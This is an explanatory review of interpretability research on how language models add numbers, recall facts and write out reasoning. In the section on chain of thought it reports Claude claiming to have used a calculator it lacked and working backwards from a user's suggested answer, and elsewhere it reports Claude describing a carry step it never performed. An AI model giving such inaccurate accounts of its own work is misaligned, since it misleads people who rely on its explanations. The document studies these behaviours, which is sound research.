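### Numbers on a helix

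Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. Nine quantities described the models' activations for a number a well: a itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of four periods:

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

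Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, as in the small network that Nanda and colleagues studied, and here the position repeats every T numbers. For example, all numbers with the same last digit have the same position on the circle with period 10, and the circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. Combining a circle with the steady increase of a gives a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

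Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their turns around each circle. For 47 + 38, this gives:

| Period | Position of 47 | Position of 38 | Total | Position of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 turn | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 turn |
| 5 | 2/5 turn | 3/5 turn | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 7/10 turn | 8/10 turn | 1 5/10 | 5/10 turn |
| 100 | 47/100 turn | 38/100 turn | 85/100 | 85/100 turn |

No step carries a 1 from the units to the tens. The numbers 85 and 185 have the same position on all four circles, so only the straight part of the helix distinguishes them.

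Adding along the straight line alone is possible in principle, but it is inaccurate in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line almost perfectly to GPT-J's representations of the numbers below 100, but adding along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Small errors matter less on the circles because neighbouring numbers can be further apart there. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10, though only 3.6 degrees on the one with period 100.

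They used patching to test whether GPT-J relies on the helix. They gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activations for that number with those the helix formula predicts for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by up to 7.21. The real activations raised it by 8.34, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit any data.

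In GPT-J, attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the two helices to the last position. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that combines the two helices. They suggest that it uses trigonometric identities, but their evidence covers only the operation's inputs and outputs.

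When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to ten or more, which they would be if the model were failing to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore attribute these errors to the last stage, where scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also score highly. System B would make the same mistake if its last digit was right but its estimate was too far off.

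### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used a substitute network that imitates the model's feed-forward layers with features, which are usually easier to interpret than individual neurons. They found two main paths. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. As in System B, the estimate and the last digit together leave only one answer, 95.

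The features for pairs of last digits are entries in a lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason why the network needs an intermediate step of this kind. Suppose that a unit receives a contribution f(a) from the first number and g(b) from the second, and is active when their total is positive. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, then

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] > 0

The same four terms also make up [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)], so at least one of those brackets must be positive. The unit is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. This means a unit of this type can't pick out exactly the pairs that add up to 5 in a single step. The network first needs units for particular combinations, and can then group those with the same result.

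Anthropic's researchers tested the two paths by suppressing features in Claude. When they suppressed the feature for a first number ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened but the estimate stayed mostly intact, and Claude answered 98, as expected if both numbers ended in 9. Suppressing the feature for 9 gave 91, but two numbers ending in 6 would suggest 92, so the exact answers are hard to interpret. The independence of the paths is more informative, because disrupting the units in column addition should also disrupt the tens, which depend on a carry from the units.

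The table entry for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. One such text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the next token was the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A stored list of sums would not explain this, because the text contains neither a plus sign nor the number 1959.

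The substitute network imitates Claude's layers with an error of about 22%, so it could miss parts of the mechanism. However, the experiments on Claude itself support the main paths.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The trace for that conversation contained the same features as before and no carry. Claude had correctly explained how to add 36 and 59, but not how the network had done it. Lindsey and colleagues think this mismatch arises because a model learns to explain addition from explanations in its training data, while its mechanism for adding develops separately as training adjusts the weights. This is a single example in which the explanation came after the answer, so it provides little evidence about explanations that a model writes before answering.

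### Whether the accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models do arithmetic without an algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that models use one, but both could be describing the same neurons. For example, a neuron's activity might rise and fall with a period of 10 as the result increases, peaking when the result ends in 8. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, this neuron responds to a position on a circle. In Nikankin and colleagues' test, the tenth of problems that activate it most are those whose result ends in 8, so it would count as a heuristic for the last digit. The finding that 91% of the top neurons match simple patterns therefore doesn't show which account is right. Claude's two paths are also consistent with both accounts describing the same neurons, since the short periods carry information about the last digit and the long ones about approximate size.

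*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence of this connection in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month is six months after August, for example, the model first calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could find the answer by moving around that circle.

They showed this by patching activations between different kinds of question. When they moved activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered February. When they moved activations from the question about August into an ordinary sum, it answered 14. Three and 15 both correspond to March, but patching produced different numbers for them, so the model had not yet converted the sum to a month. When the model named the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, patching still produced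 the correct sum in 63% of cases, so many of its errors must come from the conversion.

The addition depended on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's feed-forward neurons. The model used the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. They fell into groups by period, and each group calculated the sum's position on one circle. These neurons respond to simple numerical patterns, as in the heuristic account, and together they build the representation described in the helix account. However, Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size to steer the model's answers with them, which suggests that other parts of the network also influence the answer.

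*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests a similar connection with digits. A neuron that responds to results between 200 and 290 might belong to a circuit for one of the higher digits, and one that responds to results with a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 might belong to a circuit for the units digit. The evidence is preliminary and comes from a small number of neurons.

The studies still differ in their findings and methods. Nikankin and colleagues argue that periodic features are only part of a more complex mechanism, and some of Claude's features, such as those for numbers starting with 95, do not fit a pattern of a few simple waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum explains less of Llama3.1-8B's behaviour than of GPT-J's, and they think Llama probably uses other algorithms too. GPT-J got only 23% of additions right in Nikankin and colleagues' study, which used numbers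 up to 300 and gave the model only the addition problem. Kantamneni and Tegmark used smaller numbers and told GPT-J to output only a number.

Different networks may also learn different mechanisms. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a network trained from scratch to add single-token numbers can use several strategies, and its representations depend partly on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts its weights. So a description that fits GPT-J may be wrong for another model with the same accuracy.

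### Symbols, words and code

A model with one mechanism for addition should use it for "47 + 38 =", for a word problem about apples and for a line of code. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and ranked the neurons separately for each form.

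The three rankings agreed most on the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one form. Naganna and colleagues then kept only the neurons that all three forms shared and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. With lists of about 100 to 500 neurons per layer, this preserved nearly all the performance on addition and subtraction. Replacing the shared neurons' activations quickly reduced performance, while doing the same to equally many random neurons had little effect. The researchers left attention and the first 16 layers untouched, so a model might still use different components to read a word problem and a line of code.

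A model sometimes solved a calculation in one form but failed it in another. Naganna and colleagues copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction with about 50 neurons per layer, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Doing the same with random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model has the right circuit in both cases but activates it differently.

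That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. Both attempts involved the same two numbers, and the transferred activations came from layers where the answer was already forming, so the transfer may simply have given the failed attempt the right answer. The experiment shows that both forms encode the answer in neurons that the rest of the network can use, which is good evidence that they share machinery near the output. It does not identify where the failed attempt went wrong.

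The shared neurons also had similar, though often not identical, roles in each form. Naganna and colleagues sorted them into the types of heuristic that Nikankin and colleagues had described, and some neurons belonged to several types. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average overlap between a neuron's types in two different forms was 75%. Only 30.6% of the neurons had exactly the same types in all three forms, although the figure for addition was 53.9%.

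### Shared intermediate results and longer numbers

None of these accounts describes a table with a separate entry for each addition problem. There are 90,601 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 300, but Llama3-8B has only 3,200 top neurons for addition, so it can't be using a separate neuron for each pair. The helix needs only nine quantities per number, and Claude's table of last digits needs at most 100 entries.

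The clearest shared intermediate result is the 14 in the question about August, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Many questions lead to it, and moving it to another prompt changes the answer as expected. In Claude, "ends in 5" is also a shared result that affects the answer, but the estimate does not depend on it. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristic neurons that also share patterns across problems, but they do not explain how the network determines that a result lies between 150 and 180 before it has an answer. The evidence favours a short method made partly from stored pieces, which is closer to System B than to a list of sums or to column addition.

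A model need not work this way whenever an exact method exists. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models which of two quantities was larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. An exact method would convert both to the same unit. They measured how far apart the quantities really were as

margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

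where r is the number and s the size of its unit. With logarithms to base 10, the margin here is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. Accuracy fell sharply as the margin approached zero.

For metric lengths, the margin between the two quantities explained 69% of the variation in one model's preferences overall, but only 2% when one quantity was less than about 1.6 times the other. Two crude cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, together explained 82% overall and 76% in these close comparisons. The model therefore seems to have weighed the number against the unit without fully converting either quantity. When 110 cm is compared with 1.2 m, for example, the larger number favours 110 cm and the larger unit favours 1.2 m. Unlike the combined paths in Claude, these cues don't always determine the right answer.

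For addition, the evidence is weakest on whether the mechanism extends to longer numbers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the circuit in Llama-3.1-8B as a general and reliable algorithm. The evidence supports the claim that it works across different kinds of question, but Feucht and colleagues tested ordinary sums only with numbers up to 100. When they patched a 14 from a question about months into a sum, the probability of 114 also rose, which suggests that the transferred result had clear tens and units digits but no clear hundreds digit. GPT-J's representation of numbers also changes abruptly at 100.

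Llama models store each number up to 999 as one token and split larger numbers into several. To add larger numbers, a model would have to pass information from one group of digits to the next, and these studies did not test that step. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) showed that a small transformer can learn to add longer numbers. They trained one on addition with several digits and verified its whole algorithm, including the rare cases, in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*. It is harder to establish whether a large model trained on ordinary text learns anything similar, because its mechanism for two-digit sums does not need a repeated step.

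## Whether recall and reasoning use different parts of a model

When a language model adds two numbers, researchers can find meaningful intermediate results, such as a last digit or the 14 in the question about August. Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for such steps in factual recall and found none that explained it. If calculation has such steps and recall does not, the two might depend on different parts of the network, and damage that impairs one might leave the other intact.

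### Looking up 1,500 athletes

The team studied how Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. By removing components and checking whether the model could still answer, they narrowed the lookup to five feed-forward layers with about 50,000 neurons. Given the tokens of an athlete's name, these layers reliably produced the sport, but the team could not explain step by step how the layers did this.

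They argue that pure lookup may have no intermediate steps that people can interpret. If no property that many athletes share predicts their sport, the intermediate results can be arbitrary mixtures of individual athletes, and the only complete explanation is the full list of athletes and their sports.

The lookup could still have a structure that researchers can describe. For example, each neuron might be a weak classifier that makes errors independently of the others, and the network might add up their votes. If 1,001 such neurons voted on whether an athlete plays basketball, and each was right 55% of the time, the majority would be right about 99.9% of the time. The team found ideas like this hard to test, because whenever they ruled one out, many similar ones remained.

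Some readable features may still exist, since part of a name is sometimes a clue to the sport, and better tools might find more. The experiment also shows only that the five layers are enough to find an athlete's sport, not that they are reserved for recall. The same neurons may do other work when the text is about something else.

### Finding weights that few texts use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues looked for the parts of a model's weights that matter to only a few training texts, removed them, and measured which abilities got worse.

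Their method depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. A direction is a particular combination of changes to many weights. If the weights start at a minimum of the loss and move a small distance d in a direction with curvature c, the loss rises by about ½cd². For example, a move of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.5 if the curvature is 100, and by about 0.025 if it is 5.

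Earlier studies had found high curvature around memorised examples. A small change to the weights a passage depends on can stop the model from reproducing it exactly, so the loss on that passage rises sharply. Merullo and colleagues point out that the pattern reverses when curvature is averaged over many examples.

Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 texts, and each text has a private direction in which the loss on that text has a curvature of 100 and the loss on the other 999 does not change. The texts also share one direction, in which the loss on every text has a curvature of 5. For any one text, the private direction is 20 times as sharp as the shared one. Averaged over all the texts, however, each private direction has a curvature of 100/1,000, or 0.1, while the shared direction still has 5. The directions that look flat in the average are therefore a good place to search for weights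 that matter for only a few texts.

Calculating the curvature for billions of weights is impossible in practice, as it is for influence functions, so Merullo and colleagues approximated it for one weight matrix at a time. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the activations that entered each matrix and the gradients of the loss at its output. From these they obtained the main directions of the inputs, vⱼ, with strengths μⱼ, and the main directions of the gradients, uᵢ, with strengths λᵢ. The weight matrix W is then a sum of pieces:

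W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

Cᵢⱼ is the amount of each piece in the matrix, and the piece's curvature is about λᵢμⱼ. To edit the matrix, they kept the most curved pieces until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and set Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest. For example, if the gradient strengths are 10 and 1 and the input strengths are 5 and 1, the four pieces have curvatures of 50, 10, 5 and 1. The first has 76% of the total, so the edit removes the other three.

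Merullo and colleagues applied this to OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers, by editing two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. The edit doesn't require a list of memorised passages, although they used such passages to choose the layers and the threshold.

### What the edited model could still do

Before the edit, the model could read 64 tokens of a memorised web passage and produce the next 48 exactly in 99.9% of cases. Afterwards it could do so in 3.4%. Other abilities suffered much less, and some not at all:

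| Kind of task | Share of original score kept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions: 76.4% before, 81.2% after |
| Questions with a source supplied | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article: 76.0% before, 72.0% after |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% | TriviaQA without an article: 78.0% before, 64.8% after |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | School word problems (GSM8K): 67.5% before, 44.7% after |
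| Memorised text | 3–16% | Web passages: 99.9% before, 3.4% after |

On TriviaQA, the model lost 13 points when it had to recall the answer but only 4 when it could read the relevant article, so most of the damage must have been to recall rather than to its understanding of the questions.

General damage to the model does not explain the pattern either. The curvature edit did make the model worse at predicting ordinary text, lowering the typical probability of the right token by about 17%. But Merullo and colleagues also tested an existing method that trains a model to forget chosen passages. That method harmed ordinary prediction slightly more, yet the model still scored 61.0% on the word problems and 76.6% on TriviaQA without an article. The method was much less effective on memorised passages that the model had not been trained to forget, leaving it able to complete 60.0% of a set of historical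 quotations, compared with 16.1% after the curvature edit.

The percentages in the table are not directly comparable, because guessing gets half of the true-or-false expressions right. A model that could no longer evaluate these expressions would still keep about 65% of its original score by guessing, roughly the percentage the edited model kept in mathematics. The edited model's score on the expressions rose, so there is no sign that it lost this ability.

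A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Merullo and colleagues illustrate the improvement with the expression "False or not (True) and False", which is false. The original model answered "True" and the edited one answered "False". But the edited model wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as true, and it dealt with "or" before "and", contrary to the rule it had just written down.

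The edit also did not erase all the memorised text. With shifted prompts, the edited model's average exact reproduction grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed the memorised text completely, and expect further training could bring some of it back.

### Why arithmetic suffered

One of the word problems says that Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models both calculated 4 × 20 = 80 and 2 × 80 = 160, then set out to add 20, 80 and 160. The original model correctly got 260, but the edited one got the addition wrong and answered 220.

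Scores on other tests fit this example. The model's score fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on problems with several steps of arithmetic, and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects. It rose from 56.4% to 60.8% when the model had to deduce the order of three objects from clues. On difficult exam questions, the score fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at about 26% in computer science.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. A model of this size may have memorised arithmetic problems, in which case the edit removed the answers. Or precise calculation may need directions in the weights that the model uses for little else, in which case the edit removed part of a mechanism. They add that such directions could hold a sophisticated structure, like the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found, or narrow heuristics, like those that Nikankin and colleagues found. The edit alone doesn't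 show which of these possibilities is correct.

Studies of other models of similar size favour the second reading, because they found neurons that are used for many different sums. A method for adding could look flat for the same reason that a stored passage does. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 texts in the earlier example contain sums, and the loss on those ten has a curvature of 100 in the direction needed for addition. The average curvature over all 1,000 texts is then 1, below the shared direction's 5, so the edit would remove the method for addition first.

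Results on factual recall also support this explanation. A model has to store which city is the largest in each country, yet accuracy on this relation and other common ones hardly changed. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies, one of the rarest relations, fell by 78% of its original value. (The ranking by frequency is approximate and comes from an earlier OLMo model.) The edited model could still continue the opening of the United States Constitution, but it got stuck repeating "toil and trouble" in the witches' chant from *Macbeth*.

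So the edit spared some stored answers and damaged some calculation. The average curvature of a piece of the weights seems to depend mainly on how much of the training text uses that piece. This is related to memorisation, because weights that store a passage occurring only once are useful for little else. But average curvature does not show whether a piece stores an answer or carries out a step in working one out.

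### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Recall can also be a step in reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model could have recalled a stored answer to this exact question, or recalled the state first and then its capital.

The researchers found features for Dallas that activate features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for naming a capital, then make "Austin" more probable. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital were largely unaffected, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave answers that were not capitals.

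They also asked the same question about Oakland and used the California features they found to replace the Texas features. Claude then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. Similar replacements with places that were not US states sometimes had to be stronger to change the answer, perhaps because those places fitted less well into a mechanism for states.

Each of the two lookups is a direct mapping, but together they make a short method, with Texas as an intermediate result that the model can reuse for other questions. Reusing it also saves storage. To answer ten questions about the state of each of 1,000 cities, a model that stored every answer separately would need 10,000 entries. A model that looked up the state first would need 1,500, made up of 1,000 for the cities and 500 for ten facts about each of 50 states.

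Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes Claude as combining independent facts in this case instead of repeating a memorised response. The technical account by Lindsey and colleagues, however, reports that the two-step path coexists with a shortcut that leads to the answer without going through Texas. The swap to California shows that the Texas step affects the answer, but not how much of Claude's original confidence in "Austin" came from that step and how much from the shortcut.

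It is also unclear how common such two-step recall is. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes.

For questions like this one, looking for separate parts of the model that reason and recall makes little sense. An edit that destroyed the link between Texas and Austin would damage both Claude's memory of that fact and its reasoning about Dallas.

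### A direction between recall and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, suggest that the two might still be different modes, with something in the model that shifts it from one to the other. Their direction is a pattern in the activations, not in the weights. They collected questions that mainly need reasoning, such as working out (5 + 2) × 3, and questions that mainly need recall, such as naming the capital of the United States. At each layer, they calculated

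r = average activations for reasoning questions − average activations for recall questions

The activations come from the last token of the question, before the model has written any of its answer. Activations far along r resemble those from the reasoning questions, and activations far in the opposite direction resemble those from the recall questions.

They did this with models from four families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and six sets of questions. The same direction separated the two groups in English and Chinese, in several subjects, and in multiple-choice and open questions.

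To test whether the direction affects the answers, they added a multiple of it to the activations while the model worked:

new activations = old activations + α × r

They used a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative one for recall questions, and chose its size using separate questions. Gemma 2 improved from 29.2% to 44.7% on exam questions that needed reasoning, but Mistral improved only from 20.8% to 21.7%. On the GSM8K word problems, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points.

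One of the recall questions asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times that of another wave with speed v. Llama 3 first tried to derive the answer from the wavelength and got v/4. After a push towards recall, it correctly answered that the speed is still v, because the speed of sound in air does not depend on frequency. This was one of 184 questions that Hong and colleagues selected because the model had answered them wrongly and its activations lay on the unexpected side. The push raised accuracy on these from 0 to 21%, but since all the original answers were wrong, no change to them could have lowered the score.

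A comparison with altered problems is more informative because both sets contain the same kinds of problem, so a difference in subject cannot explain a difference in accuracy. GSM-Symbolic contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with different numbers and other details. When Hong and colleagues pushed the models away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on these new versions than on the originals. A small push slightly improved accuracy on the originals. The researchers suspect that the models had seen the originals in training and partly answered them from memory.

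The method for finding the direction is less convincing as a test of memorisation. GPT-4o sorted the exam questions by how much reasoning each seemed to need, and each of the other question sets went entirely into one of the two groups. Nobody checked which answers the models had memorised, so a word problem whose answer a model had stored would still count as a reasoning question. The direction might therefore mostly reflect what a question is about.

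In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) examined this possibility in a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. Mathematics problems are usually longer than factual questions, and in a first comparison, length alone sorted 96.5% of questions correctly. Nabi therefore chose 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length, which reduced this figure to about 65%. A single direction still sorted 99.75% of them correctly, as many as a classifier that used all 1,024 activations. But a classifier that used only the words of the questions sorted 96.0% correctly, 15 fewer of the 400 questions.

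Vocabulary alone is therefore almost enough to sort the questions, so the direction need not represent a way of answering them. For this reason, Nabi calls the second group factual recall and does not equate it with memorisation.

Nabi mainly asked whether the direction survives further training. The training method DiRL extracts such a direction once and keeps it fixed while training the model by reinforcement learning. Nabi compared the original Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, and calculated a new direction for each layer of the trained version. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.453, an angle of about 63 degrees, and fell to 0.173 in a middle layer, or about 80 degrees. The new directions still sorted up to 99.5% of the questions correctly.

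The old and new directions were still related, because two random directions among 1,024 activations would typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. But the model's activations had changed a great deal overall, and Nabi did not test whether this direction had turned more than others. The study covers one small model and one trained version, and Nabi did not use the direction to change any answers. It shows that a direction found before training can be a poor guide to the same distinction afterwards, but not that the model had started to reason differently.

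### Two systems or a difference of degree

If recall and reasoning depended on separate systems, it should be possible to damage either one without harming the other. Merullo and colleagues come close to damaging recall alone, with an edit that removed most memorised text and left logical reasoning intact. Hong and colleagues offer some evidence that reasoning can be damaged alone, since pushing a model away from reasoning lowered scores on word problems and improved scores on exam questions that needed recall.

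The clearest separation comes from an experiment by Merullo and colleagues on an image-classification network, in which 10% of the training images had random labels. After the edit, the network gave the random label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network could evidently still recognise most of the images it had learned to mislabel, much as Du and colleagues' network still calculated the true sums behind its wrong answers.

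The differences inside language models are much smaller than this might suggest. In one layer of OLMo-2 7B, the flattest half of the directions was 23.1% more active on memorised text than on other text, while the most curved tenth was 26% more active on other text than on memorised text. Both kinds of text therefore activated both kinds of direction, but in different proportions.

Hong and colleagues also found a gradual transition. Exam questions that GPT-4o rated as needing more reasoning tended to produce activations further along the direction, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for Llama 3 and 0.75 for Mistral. Activations for programming tasks, which need both remembered commands and reasoning, lay near the boundary.

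A gradual transition does not by itself rule out two separate systems, because the measurements would also form a continuous scale if every question used both systems in varying proportions. Cases where recall and calculation share components are better evidence against a strict division. In Du and colleagues' network, neurons that helped with ordinary sums also helped produce the memorised wrong answers, and Claude's reasoning about Dallas consists largely of recall.

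Recall does not seem to have a single location either. Pythia looks up an athlete's sport in its early layers, while the edit that made OLMo-2 forget passages and rare facts changed layers in the last third of the network. These findings concern different models and different kinds of memory, but neither suggests that a model stores everything it has memorised in one place.

The evidence fits a network that uses some weights for very few inputs and others for many, with most tasks relying on a mixture. Removing the rarely used weights most harms the model's ability to reproduce text verbatim, because nothing else can supply the exact words, whereas a logic puzzle can usually be solved with parts that the model also needs for other tasks. Arithmetic is harder to place, since it appears to be a reusable method that depends on rarely used weights.

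Hong and colleagues define memorisation as failure on altered problems. They leave open whether the same direction would also identify answers that a model gets right only because it saw a similar example in training. A more direct test would use answers known to depend on particular training documents.

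## Whether written-out reasoning derives the answer

A model that writes out its steps before answering can put an intermediate result into the text and read it back when it produces later tokens. This lets it carry out longer procedures than a single pass through its layers allows, though a model can also write steps that had nothing to do with how it got its answer.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

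Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and somebody swaps pairs of cups 1,000 times. One person can follow the ball in 1,000 steps. A team with a list of the swaps could finish in ten rounds. In the first round, one member works out the joint effect of swaps 1 and 2, another that of swaps 3 and 4, and so on. In each later round, they combine the previous round's results in pairs. A million swaps would take twenty rounds. The layers of a network are like these rounds, because each can do a lot of work at once but needs the output of the layer before it. A network with a fixed number of layers will therefore fail on a long enough list, unless there is a much faster way to combine the swaps.

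Nwadike and colleagues state this argument in general form. One pass through a transformer amounts to a circuit of fixed depth. Researchers do not expect such circuits to solve problems in which the number of successive steps has to grow with the input, as it does in recursion and search. The argument assumes that these problems have no shortcut. For the cups, this is a standard assumption in complexity theory. The argument also concerns inputs of unlimited length, so a model with 32 layers may still track 20 swaps correctly.

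Some problems that look sequential have a shortcut. System C carries from right to left, one column after another. But a column receives a carry exactly when the digits in some column to its right add up to ten or more and the digits in each column between the two add up to at least nine. A network could check this for all the columns at once. The fixed-depth argument therefore doesn't rule out adding long numbers in a single pass, and only experiments can show whether a particular model does this.

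Writing out the steps removes the limit in the cups example. The model writes down where the ball is after each swap, so one pass can work out the next position from the previous position and the next swap. Nwadike and colleagues cite a proof that, in an idealised setting, a transformer allowed to write t tokens can carry out any t-step computation of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer. They add that the text must be free to grow, since a model that always writes exactly five steps still has a fixed limit.

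A Turing machine must move along a tape to reach its data, so a program that takes t steps on an ordinary computer can take about t² steps on a Turing machine. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, proved that transformers can run such programs more directly by using the text as memory. Whenever the program stores a value, the model writes the value and its address. To read the value back, it finds the most recent entry with that address. For an input of length n and a program without multiplication, this takes on the order of t × log(n + t) tokens. Sorting 1,000 items takes about 10,000 steps, so, ignoring constant factors, the model would need around 130,000 tokens instead of 100 million.

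These results also depend on idealised networks. In one version, the network has to get slightly wider as the input grows, and each attention component looks at exactly one earlier position. Two other versions keep the width fixed, but in one the network writes lists of numbers instead of ordinary tokens, and the other adds a different type of layer. The theorems all show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that a model uses the steps it writes out to calculate.

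### A square root and a cosine

Lindsey and colleagues examined what Claude 3.5 Haiku was doing while it wrote out its steps. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, its features showed that it took the square root of 64, the same step it had written out. The chain of thought was faithful, meaning that it matched the process that produced the answer.

Another problem required cos(23423), which Claude cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation. They concluded that it was probably guessing. Their method could have missed, for example, a preference for values close to 1 or −1, where the cosines of random numbers most often lie.

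The researchers then asked Claude to multiply the cosine by 5, and told it that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8. Its features showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Claude moved away from 0.8. The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so somebody who only checked whether 0.8 looked reasonable might not have noticed anything wrong.

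Changing the hint in the prompt can test whether the written steps derive the answer, without looking inside the network. In the cosine problem, Claude's steps consistently ended at whatever answer the prompt suggested. In the square root problem, it always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the right answer, despite some second-guessing in the text.

An unfaithful chain of thought is not necessarily a sign of memorisation. In the unfaithful case, Claude needed the result of dividing 4 by 5 for the rest of its text, and that division is a calculation. In the faithful case, it may well have recalled the square root of 64 as a stored fact, like an entry in a multiplication table.

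According to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), about a quarter of the chain-of-thought papers it surveyed treat the written steps as a way to interpret the model. It recommends against doing this without further checks, such as patching activations. Lindsey and colleagues ran checks of this kind, but they used somewhat artificial prompts and had a clear idea of what they might find. Their examples show that both faithful and unfaithful steps occur, but don't establish how often each does.

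### Thinking as an aid to memory

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that extra thinking makes a large difference even when a model only has to recall a fact. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appeared and asked it to supply the answer without thinking first. They then asked four questions without that text, two in each direction (from the band to the club and from the club to the band). They counted a fact as known if the model answered each of the four questions correctly more than half the time.

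GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but often failed to recall them without thinking. Gemini-3-Pro directly recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited fifth of the pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited fifth. Thinking raised its recall for the least visited pages by 20.1 percentage points, almost to the level of the most visited pages without thinking. For the most visited pages, it raised recall by 11.3 points. The strongest models could recall 10 to 20% of all the facts only with thinking. Because the criterion requires correct answers to all four questions about a fact, a model may have been able to answer some of them without thinking.

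Calderon and colleagues think recall explains the models' answers better than inference from other facts, because each fact is a single link that needs no chain of inference. Thinking also enabled models to give 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with only 5 to 20% of those they had not stored. They acknowledge that inference could produce some of this difference, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

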